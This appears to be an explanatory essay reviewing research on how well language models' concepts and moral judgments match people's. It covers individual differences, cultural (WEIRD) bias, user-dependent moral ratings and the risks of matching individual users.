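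Psychologists have known for decades that averages can misrepresent individuals. *On the Dangers of Averaging Across Subjects When Using Multidimensional Scaling* warns that a map made with this standard method, which places similar items close together, often fits averaged ratings very well even when it fits no individual's ratings. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, cite a warning from 1963 that the "average person" may not resemble any actual participant. Their own data suggest that people differ widely even in their concepts of ordinary words. Co-author Celeste Kidd says in Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept* that two people picked at random have about a 12% chance of sharing a concept of a penguin.

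INDSCAL is an established alternative to averaging. Like the annotator masks in Andrews and colleagues' face model, it assumes that everyone shares the same dimensions but weights them differently. In the example, the first group would give all its weight to the action and the second to the victim. *Perceptually Uniform Construction of Illustrative Textures* (2023) used INDSCAL for its 60 participants because averaging works well only if the individual matrices are highly correlated.

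Studies of AI models often use a single human reference that pools many people's responses, even though people disagree. For example, *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) compared 77 models with one set of human embeddings derived from Hebart and colleagues' data. A pooled reference is reasonable for ranking models on everyday objects, but it can't show whether a model matches some people much better than others.

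### Models vary less than people do

*A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Ogg, Bose and colleagues, 2024) compared models with individual people as well as with the group average. It used ratings from eight people who had judged how related the words were in all 2,211 possible pairs from a set of 67. To simulate a group of participants, the researchers ran each GPT model 24 times under different names, such as "Ms. Olson" or "Dr. Kim".

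GPT-4o's average ratings correlated with the people's average at 0.740, and at 0.758 when the team left out the names. Pairs of people correlated at only 0.363 to 0.654, with a median of 0.504. It may look as if the model agrees with people better than they agree with each other, but an average contains less individual noise than one person's ratings. If any two people correlate at *r*, the averages of two groups of *n* people should correlate at about

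$$\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With eight people per group and a correlation of 0.504, this gives 0.89, so a second group of eight would probably have matched the first better than GPT-4o did. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar shortfall for figurative sentences. Models matched people's ratings fairly well, but their similarity structure matched people's much less closely than people's matched each other's.

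It is fairer to compare one simulated participant with one person. The best match that Ogg and colleagues found was 0.633, and many of the newer models fell within the range for pairs of people. By this measure, a single run of a good model resembles a given person about as much as another person does.

The simulated participants, however, resembled each other far too much. The models that best matched the human average gave nearly the same ratings under every name. GPT-3.5 came closer to the human level of disagreement but matched the average less well. Raising the randomness setting made the answers vary more but barely changed how well they matched the human average. *Measuring Alignment between Human and Artificial Intelligence with Representational Similarity Analysis* (Ogg and Wolmetz, 2024), an earlier short report, found the same trade-off in GPT-4.

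Eight people are too few to estimate how much a population varies, and all of these models are now old. But the result suggests a problem with using a model to stand in for a diverse public. Giving a model 24 names did not produce 24 points of view, and random variation is a poor substitute for the consistent differences between real people.

### Which people do models resemble?

Atari and colleagues gave GPT questions from the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, trust and politics, and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group including Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany. They were furthest from those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

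Most participants in psychology experiments come from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. The more a nation differed culturally from the United States, the less closely GPT's answers matched those of its people (a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 nations with data on cultural distance). Atari and colleagues suspect that the training text is the main cause, since people in WEIRD societies write a disproportionate share of what is online.

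Later work supports this. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, found that five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, expressed values like those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Atari told MacAndrew (2026), in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, that newer models and a Spanish translation of the survey gave largely the same results. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) tested a multilingual model in several languages. Its moral judgments varied with the language but still matched WEIRD countries best, and the differences between countries did not follow the real pattern. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) write that a model that can communicate in a language does not necessarily represent its speakers' culture appropriately.

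Surveys show whose opinions a model's answers resemble, but not whose representations it shares. Another test by Atari and colleagues comes closer to measuring representations. They gave GPT three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and asked which two were most closely related. People in WEIRD societies tend to pair hair with beard, because both belong to the same category. People elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, because shampoo is used on hair. GPT's choices were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

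This is essentially the odd-one-out task used in much of the research on representational alignment. The choice of people to compare a model with can therefore change the result, even for words that have nothing to do with morality. *Cat, Rat, Meow* suggested that people and language models differ, for example in whether they pair "cat" with "meow" or "rat", but some of that difference could be cultural.

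### Is the average American the right standard?

Even within one country, a representative sample doesn't settle what a model should match. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models rate 116 short descriptions of bad behavior from 0, "not at all wrong", to 4, "extremely wrong". A nationally representative sample of Americans had rated the same descriptions for a 2015 study.

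The models broadly agreed with people about which kinds of violation were worse. But on average they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The gap was largest for violations of loyalty, such as an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Almost every AI company's larger and more capable models were further from the human average than its smaller or earlier ones.

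So greater capability does not automatically bring a model closer to the public's moral judgments. The cause is unclear. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with the honesty developers train for, but did not test this explanation. The evidence for the trend is also limited, because it comes from a plot of only the two main directions in which the ratings varied, and the human baseline is a single sample.

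A national average can also hide differences in moral values between groups. American liberals tend to put more weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weigh the moral foundations more evenly. A model that moves away from the national average toward care and fairness could be moving closer to one large group of Americans and further from another. Measuring its distance from each group would show this, so it would be more informative than measuring its distance from the average.

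A judgment that matches a population's view isn't necessarily acceptable. In *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia compared five models' answers with the values of WEIRD countries and also checked whether the answers conflicted with human rights principles. Developers need both tests, because a model could match a country's majority perfectly and its answers could still support denying rights to a minority. Using human rights as a limit is itself a moral choice, but at least it is explicit.

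### The model's answer may depend on who is asking

All these comparisons assume that a model has one set of moral judgments. Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026), in *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, tested this in 12,000 conversations with two small models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The simulated user mentioned their profession, one of 20 such as judge, physician or debt collector, then discussed ordinary work matters over four messages without taking any moral position. The user then asked how wrong one act was, on a scale from 0 to 100.

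The user's profession affected both models' ratings of all ten acts. GPT-4.1 mini's average rating varied by 36.8 points between professions for depriving someone of pleasure and by 36.2 for breaking the law. Gemini's ratings varied most for breaking the law, by 21.7 points, but it rated killing close to 100 whatever the user's job. The differences often fitted the job. For example, GPT-4.1 mini judged cheating most harshly when the user supervised casino tables.

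Fourie and colleagues ask how much variation of this kind is acceptable. Some adjustment could be reasonable, since a soldier and a nurse may face different moral questions about killing. But the study has no human ratings, so it can't show whether casino supervisors object to cheating more than other people do. The models may just be applying a stereotype about the profession, which would be a social bias that looks like sensitivity to the user's values.

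The result also makes measurement harder. Fourie and colleagues looked for a neutral baseline, but in pilot tests the models still attributed some profession to the user. A researcher comparing a model with people should therefore vary the conversation that precedes the questions and report how much the score changes.

### Different languages, different neighbors

If concepts were the same everywhere, a developer could collect similarity judgments in one country and use them in others. *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) tested whether they are the same by comparing the semantic neighborhoods of 1,010 meanings across 41 languages. A meaning's semantic neighborhood is the other words it is closely related to. If "beautiful" is close to "woman" in one language and to "landscape" in another, the two words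 for "beautiful" align poorly even though a dictionary treats them as translations.

Words for numbers and family relations aligned best, and much better than words for common actions and natural kinds, such as animals. According to Sucholutsky and colleagues, this suggests that the meanings of common words depend strongly on the culture, history and geography of the people who use them. Wynn and colleagues' experiment used descriptions of actions, and its raters were all English speakers in the United States.

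Even a sample of English speakers can contain some of this variety. In *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, Lewis et al. (2023) suggest that people writing in a second language have "semantic accents", because associations from their first language still influence which comparisons come to mind.

Semantic neighborhoods come from how people use words, which is only indirect evidence of how they think. Sucholutsky and colleagues describe a study that tested people directly, on musical rhythm, with 39 groups in 15 countries. Every group favored rhythms whose intervals form simple whole-number ratios, but which of these rhythms they favored depended heavily on the local music. Moral concepts could have a similar mix of shared structure and local variation. If so, a developer could use data from many cultures to match a model to the shared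 part, but would have to decide separately how to handle the rest.

### Matching individuals instead

A model could match each user instead of a single reference population. This requires learning how a person's judgments differ from other people's without asking thousands of questions. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, did this with 10 to 20 judgments per person, using ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters in total. A network learned from many people how judgments tend to vary, then summarized each new person in four numbers.

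The improvement over predicting the average was small for faces and larger for art. With 20 ratings from a new person, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings of attractiveness rose from 0.590 to 0.622. For artworks, it rose from 0.43 to 0.55 with 100 ratings, and about three quarters of that gain came from the first 20 ratings.

Higashi mainly asked whether people only weight shared dimensions differently, as INDSCAL assumes, or sometimes prefer opposite ends of them. Different weights were enough to explain how people differed on faces. But for artworks, 28% of raters preferred the opposite end to the population average on the abstract-to-figurative dimension, where people differed most, so the average gives the wrong direction for them. Preferences on this dimension varied continuously rather than splitting into separate groups. Their average was only 0.62 standard deviations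 from zero, and a normal distribution with that average would put 27% of people on the opposite side.

The amount of disagreement depended on who rated the artworks. Among 129 university students in Japan and China who rated some of the same artworks, only 3.1% had preferences that ran against the population's overall, compared with 9.6% in the original sample. A researcher who studied only the students might have concluded that an average was good enough.

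Developers might prefer to match demographic groups, which takes less data than matching individuals. Higashi's results suggest that this could miss most of the variation between people. The four numbers describing each person predicted how much that person liked abstract art but contained almost no information about age or sex. They also contained little information about ancestry in the face judgments that Andrews and colleagues collected. Andrews and colleagues could infer annotators' ancestry quite accurately from their own model, perhaps because its masks keep more detail by describing each annotator with many more numbers.

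None of Higashi's datasets covered moral judgments, where matching the individual is also harder to justify. An assistant that learns its user likes abstract paintings affects nobody else, but one that learns a landlord's view of which tenants are alike may help the landlord discriminate. A public service also has to apply the same rules to everyone, even if people disagree about them. Ogg and colleagues propose aligning models with experts as well as the general public. This makes sense for medicine, but there is no comparable agreement about who is an expert on loyalty.

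Matching a model's representations to an individual user's therefore seems best suited to understanding what that user means. Anything that affects other people seems to need limits that don't depend on the user. An assistant could use a model of how the landlord sees tenants to explain why a screening rule is unfair, without adopting the landlord's view.

### The risks of a closer match

Sucholutsky and colleagues name three risks of representational alignment: people may find it harder to tell a model's output from a person's, developers may choose the wrong people to align with, and that choice may cause biases later. They add that developers may make the choice without realizing it, for example by recruiting whoever is available online.

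Ogg and colleagues' results show how the first risk could arise. Fake survey responses from one model might currently be detectable because they are too similar. A model that reproduced the variation among real people would be more useful for simulating a population, but its fake responses would no longer have that telltale similarity. Fraudulent reviews and political comments could become harder to detect for the same reason.

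Matching a model to individuals adds a privacy risk. If 20 judgments are enough to predict some of a person's other judgments, an employer could use a harmless-looking questionnaire to estimate opinions that an applicant never agreed to share. Higashi warns of misuse in hiring and surveillance, and released the code and overall results but withheld the numbers describing individuals.
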